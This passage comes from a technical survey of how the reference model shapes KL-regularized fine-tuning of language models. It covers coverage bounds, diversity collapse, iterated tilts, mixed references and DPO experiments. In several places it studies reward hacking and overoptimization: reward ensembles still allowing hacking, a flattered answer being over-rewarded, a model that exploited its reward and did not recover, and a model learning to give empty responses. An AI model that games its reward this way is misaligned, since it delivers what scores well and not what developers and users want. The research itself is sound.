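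Cha and Cho describe a similar effect in DPO, where the learning signal from a pair of answers fades once the trained model has moved far enough from the reference. Here too, β determines how early the signal fades. If the preferred answer starts out 10,000 times less probable than the rejected one, the signal starts at 0.5 out of a maximum of 1. By the time the two answers are equally probable, it is 0.28 at β = 0.1 but 0.0001 at β = 1, so with the larger β, training nearly stops before the model reaches even odds.

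In continuous control, where a policy chooses numbers such as joint forces, the same unlimited penalty can destabilize training. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied locomotion and hand-manipulation tasks with a reference that imitates expert demonstrations. Both the policy and the reference choose actions from a normal distribution, with means μ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ and σ₀, and the KL divergence between them is

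log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − 1/2

If the two means differ by 0.1, that difference contributes 0.5 to the divergence at σ₀ = 0.1, 50 at σ₀ = 0.01 and 5,000 at σ₀ = 0.001. Rudner and colleagues prove that the training gradient also grows without limit as σ₀ shrinks, in proportion to 1/σ₀². The problem arises in practice because a neural network that imitates experts becomes more certain in situations the experts never visited, when it should become less certain. With such a reference, learning was slow and unstable and ended in worse policies. They argue that imposing a minimum on σ₀ would stop this growth but would still pull the policy towards the reference's poor choices in those situations. They instead used a reference whose uncertainty grows with distance from the demonstrations.

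The explosion probably does not carry over to language models, because it comes from differentiating the reference's log-probability with respect to a continuous action, whereas a language model picks tokens from a finite list. The misplaced certainty may still carry over. A reference that is confidently wrong on unfamiliar prompts pulls the trained model towards its errors, and a narrow reference does so more strongly than a broad one.

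### Coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give the search problem a precise form. They count two costs of learning: the answers that someone has to score and the samples that the algorithm has to draw from a model. Their measure of the reference is the coverage coefficient

C_cov = the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and outputs

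A low C_cov means good coverage. For the rare answer raised to a probability of 50%, C_cov is 10 when the reference gives it 5% and 5,000 when the reference gives it 0.01%. C_cov cannot exceed exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the range of the reward.

Their lower bound concerns a simplified family of models, the tilts of the reference by a weighted sum of d features of the output. This roughly corresponds to a language model in which only the last layer changes. They assume that the best tilt belongs to the family, that features and weights have length at most one, and that rewards differ by at most one. An algorithm learns the features of an output only by sampling it. Under these conditions, any algorithm that works on every problem with a coverage coefficient up to C must, on some of them, either obtain scores for at least an eighth of all possible outputs or draw a number of samples of order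 at least

min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C }

When d is at least 1/β³, the first term is never the smallest and can be ignored. The proof uses a problem with a single good output, unknown to the algorithm, to which the reference gives little probability. An algorithm could tilt the reference in some direction and sample from the result, but in many dimensions almost every guessed direction leaves the good output as rare as before. The alternative is to sample from the reference until the output appears, which takes about C draws. This is a worst case, so particular tasks may be much easier, for instance when mediocre answers help locate better ones.

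Foster and colleagues also prove that poor coverage need not increase the number of scores required. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of answers from the reference but asks for scores only when a pair differs enough from earlier pairs. It fits a reward to these scores, ignores the fitted reward where the data are too thin to support it, and samples from the resulting tilt by drawing from the reference and rejecting most of the draws. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of d² R_max²/(β min{ε, β}) scores to come within ε of the best objective value, whatever the coverage. Coverage still affects the number of samples, which is C_cov R_max²/β² times the square of the number of scores. After training, each answer from the finished system also takes about C_cov draws.

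Under the same assumptions, ordinary training cannot always remove that last problem by storing the result in the weights. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm that explores only with models from the family, and returns one of them, can both use few scores and run in polynomial time. Their result for learning token by token is more hopeful. Running time can then depend on coverage of individual tokens instead of complete answers, provided that a model in the simplified family can represent the best tilt one token at a time. For example, an answer that requires ten steps, each with a 40% chance of going right, has a probability of about 0.01%, so coverage of the complete answer is poor even though each step on its own is easy to find.

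Best-of-n sampling can only return an output that appears among its n draws, so it can raise an output's probability to at most n times the reference probability. Best-of-16 therefore cannot raise an answer from 0.01% to more than 0.16%, however high its reward. Returning the highest-scoring answer half the time takes 14 draws if the reference gives it a probability of 5%, and about 6,900 if the reference gives it 0.01%.

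The three kinds of reference have no fixed ranking, because coverage depends on the outputs one wants. Preference training raises the probability of clear, helpful answers, so an aligned reference probably covers those better than a pretrained model, which may continue a question with more questions. Foster and colleagues cite several studies that found good coverage in existing pretrained models on tasks of interest. An aligned reference is at a disadvantage on outputs that its earlier reward penalized or ignored. C_cov compares each reference only with its own tilt, so a low value can simply mean that the target is unambitious.

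### Does the objective itself cause collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that diversity collapse is built into the objective of KL-regularized training, though people often blame it on poor exploration or faulty optimization. They call a target distribution diverse if it assigns high probability to all high-reward outputs, and they give two reasons why the usual target is not diverse.

The reward and β can also narrow the tuned model's outputs. If the reference gives two outputs the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one ends up about 10⁴³ times as probable. Even a difference of 0.005, which could easily be noise in a learned reward model, gives odds of nearly 150 to 1. Raising β or rounding the rewards would help, but replacing an aligned reference with a pretrained one would make little difference, because no realistic difference in reference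 probabilities offsets a factor of 10⁴³.

The other reason is the ratio rule. When two responses earn equal rewards, the reference alone sets the ratio of their probabilities, so changing β doesn't affect it and a broader reference is the direct remedy. A developer who trains on pass/fail checks therefore has more to gain from a broad reference than one who combines a fine-grained reward model with a very small β.

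*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach what seems to be the opposite conclusion, that KL regularization prevents mode collapse because a tilt never removes an output completely. The disagreement is about what counts as mode collapse. Under the paper's definition, an output with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is still covered, even though no user will ever see it.

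GX-Chen and colleagues' main language-model experiment fits their theory only in part. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 in a given format, with a reward of 1 for both. Across a range of values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, mostly 1, which the starting model already favoured. By the ratio rule, the ideal result is the starting model's own split, whatever β is. Runs that ended on different answers cannot all have reached that split. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), states that the objective causes collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used", but for equal rewards the training process seems to have added to the collapse.

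Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this could happen. They analyse training that follows the exact gradient of the average reward, without a penalty, and show that the log-ratio of two outputs changes at the rate p₁a₁ − p₂a₂, where p is an output's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average. If two correct outputs earn the same reward, a is the same for both, so the ratio shifts further towards the more common one for as long as wrong answers keep the average below that reward. Suppose two correct answers start at 40% and 10%, with wrong answers making up the other half. By the time the wrong answers have fallen to 1%, the ratio between the correct ones has grown from 4 to 1 to about 30 to 1. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards the reference's, but only weakly when β is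 small. Sinha and colleagues counter the drift by dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears among the sampled answers. A broad reference would give training more variety to start from, but would not prevent the drift.

Other explanations also concern training. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) blame the direction of the divergence between model and target that reinforcement learning implicitly minimizes. This direction lets the model concentrate on some likely regions of the target and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues reply in effect that a flexible enough model reaches the same target in either direction, which is true at the optimum but may not describe a short training run. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that only one of four common ways of adding the penalty to the training code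 gives the correct gradient on average. Another has an average gradient of zero, so the reference exerts no systematic pull, and it made training unstable in their mathematics experiments. A training recipe can therefore name a reference that has little influence on the result.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the reward and keeps the reference. They pick an anchor, a good output that the reference favours. Every output above a quality threshold then gets the anchor's reward plus β times the log of the ratio between the anchor's probability and its own under the reference. In the 80/20 example, the second answer gets a bonus of β log 4, or 1.4β, and the tilt gives both answers the same probability. With the remedy, many of the runs on the 1-or-2 task ended near an even split. Results on open-ended chat were less clear. The average number of distinct answers was 4.0 for the starting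 model, 3.9 to 4.0 after ordinary training and 4.1 to 4.6 with the remedy, with standard errors of about 0.25.

The bonus applies only to outputs sampled during training, so it cannot help a good answer that is never sampled. It also weakens the reference's protection against errors in the reward. All outputs that pass the threshold end up equally probable, so a rare bad output that mistakenly passes receives the same bonus as an equally rare good one. At a reference probability of 0.01%, that bonus is about 9β.

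## Tilting a model that has already been tilted

Preference training approximates a tilt, so an aligned model's probabilities already reflect one reward. Using that model as the reference for more training tilts the original model a second time, and the combined effect of the two rounds follows from the formula for π*.

### Tilts multiply

Call the original reference π₀. Training with a reward r₁ and a penalty weight β₁ turns it into the aligned model π₁. Another round with r₂ and β₂, this time with π₁ as the reference, gives π₂. For a given prompt,

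π₁(y) = π₀(y) exp( r₁(y)/β₁ ) / Z₁

π₂(y) = π₁(y) exp( r₂(y)/β₂ ) / Z₂

Substituting the formula for π₁ into the one for π₂ gives

π₂(y) = π₀(y) exp( r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂ ) / (Z₁Z₂)

Z₁ and Z₂ do not depend on the output, so π₂ is a single tilt of the original model by r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂. Swapping the two rounds would give the same model.

Training against π₀ with penalty weight β₂ and the reward r₂ + (β₂/β₁) r₁ would also produce π₂. Choosing an aligned reference therefore has the same effect as adding its old reward to the new one. If β₁ is 0.1 and β₂ is 1, a point of the old reward counts ten times as much as a point of the new one. Raising β₂ weakens the effect of the new reward but leaves r₁/β₁ unchanged, so a very strong penalty returns the aligned model rather than the original.

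This helps when the two rewards concern different things. A developer who trains a chat model on mathematics keeps its earlier training against harmful answers without needing the old reward model, which the chat model's developer may never have released. In the earlier harm example, matching the aligned reference from the pretrained one took an extra reward gap of 6.5β, which is the strength of the first tilt. But the mistakes in r₁ also carry over to the new model.

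If two rounds use the same reward, with penalty weights β₁ and β₂, the result is a single tilt with weight 1/(1/β₁ + 1/β₂). After i rounds at the same weight β, the result is a single tilt at β/i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives this equivalence for reference resets, where each round's result becomes the next round's reference.

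The table continues the three-output example from the first section, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1 in every round.

| Rounds | Equivalent single β | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | KL from previous round | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.09 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 1.21 |
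| 3 | 1/3 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 1.83 |

The original model favours A, the output with the lowest reward, so the first round spreads the probability out. Entropy then comes close to its maximum of log 3, about 1.10 nats, before later rounds concentrate the probability on C. An aligned model can therefore be more varied than the original on prompts where the original favoured poor answers. The loss of variety may only appear when someone tilts the aligned model again.

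### Distance from the original model

The KL divergence from π₂ to π₀ is the average under π₂ of log(π₂/π₀). Writing π₂/π₀ as (π₂/π₁) × (π₁/π₀) splits that average in two:

KL(π₂‖π₀) = KL(π₂‖π₁) + E_{y∼π₂}[ log( π₁(y)/π₀(y) ) ]

This holds for any three models, whether or not they are tilts, as long as every output π₂ can produce has nonzero probability under the other two. Training against the aligned model penalizes only KL(π₂‖π₁). The other term can still grow, so the penalty alone does not limit the distance from the pretrained model.

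When π₁ is a tilt of π₀, the unpenalized term equals E_{π₂}[r₁]/β₁ − log Z₁, so it increases whenever the new round raises the expected value of the old reward r₁. After two rounds of the example, KL(π₂‖π₁) is 0.27 and the unpenalized term is 0.94, so KL(π₂‖π₀) is 1.21. In the third round, the penalized distance is 0.10, while the distance from π₀ is 1.83.

A developer who knew the largest value of π₁/π₀ could still set a limit, because the unpenalized term cannot exceed the logarithm of that value. That logarithm is 1.32 in the example, but it can be very large for long answers because small shifts per token add up.

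The unpenalized term can also be negative. Suppose the pretrained model, with a 40% harm rate, and the aligned model, with a 0.1% harm rate, differ only in how they divide probability between harmful and harmless outputs. If training returns the aligned model to the pretrained model's harm rate, the KL divergence of the result is zero from the pretrained model but 2.09 from the aligned model. An aligned reference therefore penalizes the return to harmful behaviour, while a pretrained reference does not.

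The KL divergence from the original model also grows faster than the number of rounds. If the rewards of the original model's outputs follow a normal distribution with variance V, then k rounds at β end at a KL divergence of k²V/(2β²) from the original, so the square root of the KL divergence adds up from round to round. This nearly holds in the three-output example, where the square roots for the first two rounds, 0.58 and 0.52, add up to 1.10, which is also the square root of the total divergence, 1.21. By the same rule, ten rounds of 1 nat each would end about 100 nats from the original. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a budget of 20 nats was enough for the model to learn to give empty responses.

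### Shared and independent errors

A reward model's score is the true reward plus an error, r + ε. After k rounds with the same reward model, the exponent of the combined tilt is k(r + ε)/β. The reward and the error grow at the same rate, so repeating the tilt amplifies the same mistakes without increasing the reward relative to the error. If each round uses a different reward model with an independent error, the exponent is (kr + ε₁ + … + ε_k)/β. The reward term still grows in proportion to k, but the errors partly cancel, and their sum typically grows only as √k.

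Suppose the better of two answers deserves one point more than the other, and a reward model's error in that difference is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. The table shows how often the combined tilt favours the worse answer.

| Rounds | Same reward model every time | Half of the error variance shared | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 16% | 10% | 2.3% |
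| 9 | 16% | 9% | 0.1% |

With half the variance shared, the figure never drops below about 8%, however many rounds follow. Reusing one reward model makes each of its mistakes worse without changing how many pairs it gets wrong. If the model scores the better answer one point too low relative to the other, one round at β = 1 divides that answer's odds by 2.7, and nine rounds divide them by about 8,100.

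Separately trained reward models still share many errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs generalized better than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model. But even the better ensembles allowed some kinds of reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors. The result carries over to successive rounds, since k tilts at β by k different reward models equal one tilt at β/k by their average. A developer who retrains a reward model from the same pretrained checkpoint should probably expect something like the middle column of the table.

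Retraining does have another benefit, because the developer can collect new comparisons on the answers that the current model gives. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) estimates the gain. It measures distance as d = √KL and fits the true reward after reinforcement learning with d(a − b log d), where a and b are fitted constants. If a developer covers the same distance in k rounds of d/k, each with a fresh reward model, the total becomes

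d(a − b log d + b log k)

The gain from k rounds is b·d·log k, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add. The formula can hold only up to some number of rounds, because more rounds make each one shorter and the fitted law should break down at very short distances. The gain also depends on using a fresh reward model each round, since k rounds with the same reward model are equivalent to a single longer run. Fresh reward models don't change the a term, including its share of the damage from reward noise. The formula may overstate that damage, though. If the errors are independent across rounds, they push the model in different directions, and it ends up closer to the original than the sum of the distances suggests.

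Retraining the reward model does not correct the old errors if the model aligned with the old one remains the reference. Suppose the first reward model scores a flattering answer two points above an honest one, when it should score one point below it. At β = 1, the first round adds 2 to the log-odds of flattery. A second round with a perfectly accurate reward subtracts 1, which leaves the odds of flattery at 2.7 times their original value. A third round, also with the accurate reward, would only restore the original odds. Restarting from the original model with the accurate reward would divide the odds by 2.7 in a single round.

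Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared these options over four rounds. They trained a 410-million-parameter model with PPO against 70-million-parameter reward models, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges. In each round they collected preferences on the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions and trained a new reward model. Training it on the pooled preferences from all rounds worked best. After a single round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but with retrained reward models it stayed positive. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and slight overoptimization remained after the fourth.

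Restarting from the supervised model in every round was the most robust choice. The final model is then roughly the supervised model tilted once by the newest reward model, so earlier mistakes don't carry over. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest model instead, the distances compounded, and a model that had exploited its reward in the second round did not recover, with an average true score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. This fits the product rule, but it is weak evidence about the reference itself because β was only 0.0001. Even 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02 points, so the starting point probably mattered much more than the penalty. The drawback of restarting is that every round begins from the weaker supervised model.

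### The link with mirror descent

Taking a KL-penalized step and then moving the reference to the result is one iteration of mirror descent, a standard optimization method that limits how far each update can move (Zhang, 2026, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*). In mirror descent, β only sets the size of a step and does not affect the final result.

According to *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), training with a fixed reference aims at the KL-regularized target however long it lasts, while training with a reference that moves every round aims at the highest reward with no penalty. In the three-output example, a fourth round would raise C's probability to 0.96 and a tenth to 0.9999. The number of rounds is therefore part of the penalty setting. A recipe with a reported β of 1 that resets its reference ten times has the same ideal target as one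 with β = 0.1 and no resets.

Zhang's own method updates the reference almost continuously. Large training systems generate samples with slightly outdated copies of the model, and his method uses the copy that generated each sample as that sample's reference. This removes the need for a separate reference model, but it also means that the model is not tied to any fixed reference.

He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, analysed the same procedure for DPO. If the same true reward underlies the preferences in every round, one part of the remaining gap to the best reward shrinks as β/T after T rounds. Another part, caused by learning each round's reward from limited data, grows with the number of rounds. They also tried a momentum step, which pushes each new model further in the direction of its latest change before it becomes the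 next reference. With momentum of 0.3, the rewards from three rounds have weights of 1.39, 1.3 and 1 in the final tilt, so the earliest reward and its errors count most. Starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct, two rounds with momentum won 37.53% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 37.65% for three ordinary rounds.

In reinforcement learning outside language models, *Leverage the Average* shows that the KL penalty between successive policies in mirror descent implicitly averages all past estimates of how good each action is, so estimation errors average out instead of accumulating. Davey, Shilova and colleagues (2025), in *StaQ*, write the policy as the exponential of a weighted sum of those past estimates, which has the same form as the product rule for tilts.

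That benefit comes from making a new estimate in every round. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) notes that the errors cancel only under specific conditions, for example when each new error has mean zero regardless of the earlier ones. An unchanged reward model violates this condition because it makes the same error every time. The averaging results therefore support retraining the reward model between rounds, not reusing the old one.

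### Mixing pretrained and aligned references

A developer can also penalize distance from several references at once. Let the references π₁, …, π_K have weights α₁, …, α_K that add up to one, and let the penalty be β Σ_i α_i KL(π‖π_i). *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gives the exact solution:

π*(y) = π_mix(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

π_mix(y) = π₁(y)^α₁ × … × π_K(y)^α_K / F

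Here F is the sum of the numerator over all outputs. Collecting the logarithms turns the weighted sum of KL divergences into KL(π‖π_mix) − log F. Since F does not depend on π, the problem becomes the ordinary KL-regularized problem with π_mix as the single reference.

If one reference is the original model π₀ and the other is its tilt π₁, with weight λ on the tilt, then

π₀(y)^(1−λ) π₁(y)^λ ∝ π₀(y) exp( λ r₁(y)/β₁ )

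This mixture is the original model tilted with penalty weight β₁/λ, so mixing the original model and its first tilt equally halves the strength of that tilt. In the three-output example, the equal mix gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.54, 0.25 and 0.21. A developer who controls the first round could get the same reference by raising β₁, so mixing is mainly useful when the aligned model comes from someone else.

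If the 40% and 0.1% models differ only in how they divide probability between harmful and harmless outputs, their equally weighted geometric mean has a harm rate of 2.5%. Before rescaling, it gives the harmful class √(0.4 × 0.001) = 0.020 and the harmless class √(0.6 × 0.999) = 0.774. Penalizing the KL divergence in the other direction, from the references to the model, replaces the geometric mean with the ordinary average, which has a harm rate of 20%. An earlier approximation, which Le and colleagues derived from a lower bound on the objective, uses the harmonic mean and gives about 0.3%. The form of the penalty can therefore change the harm rate by a factor of 75, even with the same references and weights.

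The 2.5% also depends on the assumption about the two models. If the aligned model gives a much narrower range of harmless answers than the pretrained model, the geometric mean loses probability wherever the two models favour different answers. If this cuts the harmless total to a quarter and leaves the harmful total unchanged, the harm rate of the mix rises to 9.4%.

Mixing has a similar effect on coverage. If the pretrained model splits two equally good answers 80/20 and the aligned model splits them 99/1, their equal geometric mix splits them about 95/5. For a fixed target, the mix's coverage coefficient is at most the weighted geometric mean of the references' coefficients, so an equal mix of references with coefficients of 10 and 5,000 has a coefficient of at most 224. If any reference gives an output zero probability, so does the mix, whereas the ordinary average keeps every output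 that at least one reference can produce.

Mixing the original model into the reference can also stop repeated rounds from removing the anchor. Suppose every round uses a reference with weight λ on the latest model and 1 − λ on the original. Earlier tilts then shrink by a factor of λ each round, and if the reward stays the same, the total approaches a single tilt at β(1 − λ). In the example with λ = 0.5, the probability of C would approach 0.71 as the rounds continued. Past estimates fade in the same way in the policy that Davey and colleagues analyse, because its update includes an entropy bonus as well as the KL penalty.

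Training can apply the mixed penalty exactly by adding the separate log-ratios for each sampled answer. Sampling from the mix is harder, because multiplying the models' next-token probabilities and rescaling at every token gives a different distribution over complete answers. Zhang points out the same problem for tilts, where token-level targets combine into the tilt over complete answers only if the accumulated rescaling factors are the same for every answer. Averaging two models' weights, as Wolf and colleagues did in some runs, is different from averaging their log-probabilities, which do not change linearly with the weights.

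### Where the algebra fails

The product rule applies to tilts, and supervised fine-tuning is not one, so in the usual sequence of training stages π₀ is the supervised model. The path from the pretrained model to a chat model includes an additional factor, π_sft/π_pre, from fine-tuning. The KL decomposition still holds for all these models because it does not assume that any of them is a tilt.

An equal mix of a pretrained model and a chat model weakens the effects of supervised fine-tuning as well as those of preference training. If fine-tuning multiplied the odds that the model answers a question rather than continuing with more questions by 100, the mix multiplies them by only 10. Mixing the chat model with the supervised model instead weakens only the effects of preference training.

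The rule also assumes that every round reaches its optimum. The derivation in the first section shows that a model π that differs from the ideal tilt π* loses only β KL(π‖π*) on the objective, which is 0.01 points at β = 0.001 and a distance of 10 nats. Closing the gap therefore barely improves the objective, so a small β makes the ideal tilt stronger but also harder to reach in training.

Errors of this kind add up like errors in the reward. If the trained model differs from the ideal π₁ by a factor exp(δ(y)), the ideal result of the next round has the exponent r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂ + δ. Resetting the reference makes δ part of the next target, whereas later training against a fixed reference could still correct it. Sinha and colleagues describe a drift toward the more common of two equally correct answers. This drift acts in the same direction every round, and even a perfect second round would keep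 the lopsided ratio left by the first.

The version of the product rule from He and colleagues defines each round's reward as β log(π_new/π_old), so it holds however badly the training went. It describes what the models did, but not whether that matched the reward the developer intended. Training can, however, contradict the prediction that i rounds at β are equivalent to a single tilt at β/i. When Ackermann and colleagues compared reference resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, the proxy rewards were similar, as predicted, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets.

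## Training experiments that change the reference

The formula for π* contains the reference but not the starting point, so a clean test of the reference changes the reference and keeps the starting point fixed. DPO makes this test easy to run because its loss uses the reference only to score the two answers in each pair, and any language model can supply those scores, whatever its size or origin.

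### A stronger reference for the same starting model

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran this test on two supervised models with 7 billion parameters each, one built from Mistral-7B and the other, Tulu 2, from Llama 2. They trained both with DPO on about 64,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had rated. The reference was either the supervised model itself, which is the default, or one of two released chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The scores are win rates in percent on the 804 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one by GPT-4. They are corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers.

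| Reference | Reference's own score | Mistral-7B, 7.57 before DPO | Tulu 2, 8.50 before DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model itself | 7.57 or 8.50 | 16.25 (β = 0.01) | 10.46 (β = 0.02) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 (β = 1) | 7.85 (β = 1) |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 (β = 0.01) | 11.17 (β = 1) |

Mistral-Instruct was the best reference for the Mistral model but harmed Tulu 2, which scored lower than before this training at every β and produced degenerate text at β = 0.1 and lower. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, by far the strongest reference, helped Tulu 2 a little but did worse than the default reference when used to train Mistral.

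Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to be similar to the model in training. This fits the two Mistral models, which share a pretrained model. It explains the case of Tulu 2 and Llama 3 less well, because they have different pretrained models and even split text into different tokens. Liu and colleagues also have no measure of similarity to test the idea with, because estimates of the KL divergence between two such models are very noisy.

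Some of the differences are too small to interpret. On 804 prompts, a win rate near 10% has a standard error of about one point from the choice of prompts alone, and the table reports each combination at its best β, chosen on the same benchmark. The 0.7-point gain for Tulu 2 could easily be noise, but the four-point gain for Mistral probably isn't.

The best β for the Mistral model rose from 0.01 to 1 with the stronger reference, which suggests that the model improved by copying the reference's preferences. A model's margin is the log-odds it gives to the preferred answer over the rejected one. DPO's learning signal for a pair is proportional to 1 − σ(β(m − m_ref)), where m is the margin of the model in training and m_ref is the reference's. When m is half a nat above m_ref, the signal is 0.7% of its maximum at β = 10 and 49.9% at β = 0.01. With a large β, training therefore raises each margin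 to about the reference's level and little further. If the reference is stronger than the starting model, this amounts to copying the stronger model's preferences into the weaker one. At β = 10, where the loss does little else, the Mistral model scored 18.74, above the 16.25 of ordinary DPO.

No model trained with Mistral-Instruct as the reference beat Mistral-Instruct itself, so a developer who has that chat model could deploy it instead. The experiment is evidence that a weaker related model can learn from a chat model through the reference term, but it is little evidence about further training of the chat model.

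### References from an earlier round of preference training

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues used their best DPO model, which scores 16.24, as the reference for a new round of training. They started again from the supervised Mistral model and trained on the same pairs. The scores were 15.20 at β = 10, 16.75 at β = 1, 14.99 at 0.1, 15.07 at 0.01 and 14.80 at 0.005. They take the 16.75 score as further evidence for stronger references, but the half-point gain over 16.24 is well within the noise.

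The product rule for tilts roughly predicts this result. The reference was already tilted at β = 0.01, so tilting it again at β = 1 with the same preferences is equivalent to a single tilt at 0.0099, which is almost no change. Tilting it again at 0.01 is equivalent to a single tilt at 0.005. A single run at 0.005 scored 12.36 in the original experiment, while the two rounds at 0.01 scored 15.07. Two rounds may have been gentler than one run of the same nominal strength, but one comparison with a standard error of nearly two points isn't enough to be sure.

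Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, got a clearer gain from an aligned reference, but with a modified loss. They focus on pairs where the reference prefers the rejected answer, so its margin is negative. DPO's signal fades there as soon as the trained model's margin passes the reference's, even if the trained model still prefers the rejected answer. They call this premature satisfaction. In their example, the reference's margin is −3 and the trained model's has reached −1. At β = 1, the signal is down to 0.12.

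The signal in this example would fade much less at the values of β that people use with DPO, such as 0.1, where it would still be 0.45, against 0.5 at the start of training. The fading still matters because log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens, so margins between whole answers can be much larger than 3. If the reference's margin is −100 and training has raised the model's to −50, the signal at β = 0.1 is 0.7% of its maximum, even though the model still strongly prefers the wrong answer.

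A KL-regularized optimum is supposed to keep part of the reference's ranking, so it can still give a worse answer the higher probability. The penalty is then working as defined, but the result is a fault for a developer who expects the better answer to be more probable in the finished model.

Yuan and colleagues also measured how often the reference assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer than to the chosen one. They tested three versions of Llama-3-8B: the pretrained model, a supervised model and an aligned model they had trained with SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference. The stronger references ranked more pairs correctly, but even the aligned one ranked the rejected answer higher on about 45% of the training pairs. Some of those errors probably occur because a text's total probability depends on its length.

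Their modified loss, HyPO, sets the reference's margin to zero wherever it is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They used it to compare references directly. When training started from their supervised Llama-3-8B, the model scored 34.7 on AlpacaEval 2 with the SimPO model as the reference and 29.3 with the default reference. When it started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores were 49.5 and 45.3. SimPO training alone scores 30.7 and 46.0 from these starting points, so unlike in the Mistral runs, the models trained with the SimPO reference outperformed that reference.

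However, in the runs from the instruct model, the win rate without the length correction barely changed (46.2 against 45.9). Also, because the new loss doesn't use the reference on nearly half of the pairs, its optimum is no longer a tilt of that reference. The result is good evidence for aligned references within HyPO but weaker evidence for them in ordinary KL-regularized training.

### Moving the reference during training

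Trust Region DPO (Gorbatovski et al., ICLR 2025) replaces DPO's reference with the current model at regular intervals. Each replacement resets m − m_ref to zero, which restores the learning signal to half its maximum. Its developers were trying to solve a different problem, which is that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answer along with that of the rejected one. They argue that moving the reference prevents this.

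Yuan and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues both ran the method against ordinary DPO, with rather different results.

| Starting model | Test | DPO | Trust Region DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, supervised | AlpacaEval 2 | 22.6 | 24.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 35.1 | 36.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised | AlpacaEval 2 | 24.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.9 | 46.7 |
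| Pythia 1B, supervised | Summarization | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B, supervised | Summarization | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, supervised | Summarization | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, supervised | Summarization | 71.6 | 73.4 |

The moving reference helped in all four tests on general instructions and made almost no difference on summaries. Yuan and colleagues tried only 0.01 and 0.1 for the penalty strength β, and resetting the reference makes the ideal tilt stronger at the same β. If ordinary DPO was too tightly constrained in those runs, some of the gain may come from a smaller effective β.

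Ackermann and colleagues tested that possibility, though with GRPO instead of DPO. In their summarization experiment, a large public reward model stood in for the human judge and labeled about 278,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a smaller reward model on those labels, trained the policy against the smaller model, and used the large model to check whether the policy had really improved. They reset the reference every 200 steps and tuned β separately for the runs with and without resets. In another experiment, on general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, GPT-4.1 Nano provided both the preferences and the final evaluations. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model's answer to a given reference answer.

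| Model and task | Before RL | No penalty | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | – | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.6% | – | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, summaries | 16.4% | – | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 28.1% | – | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, AlpacaFarm | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
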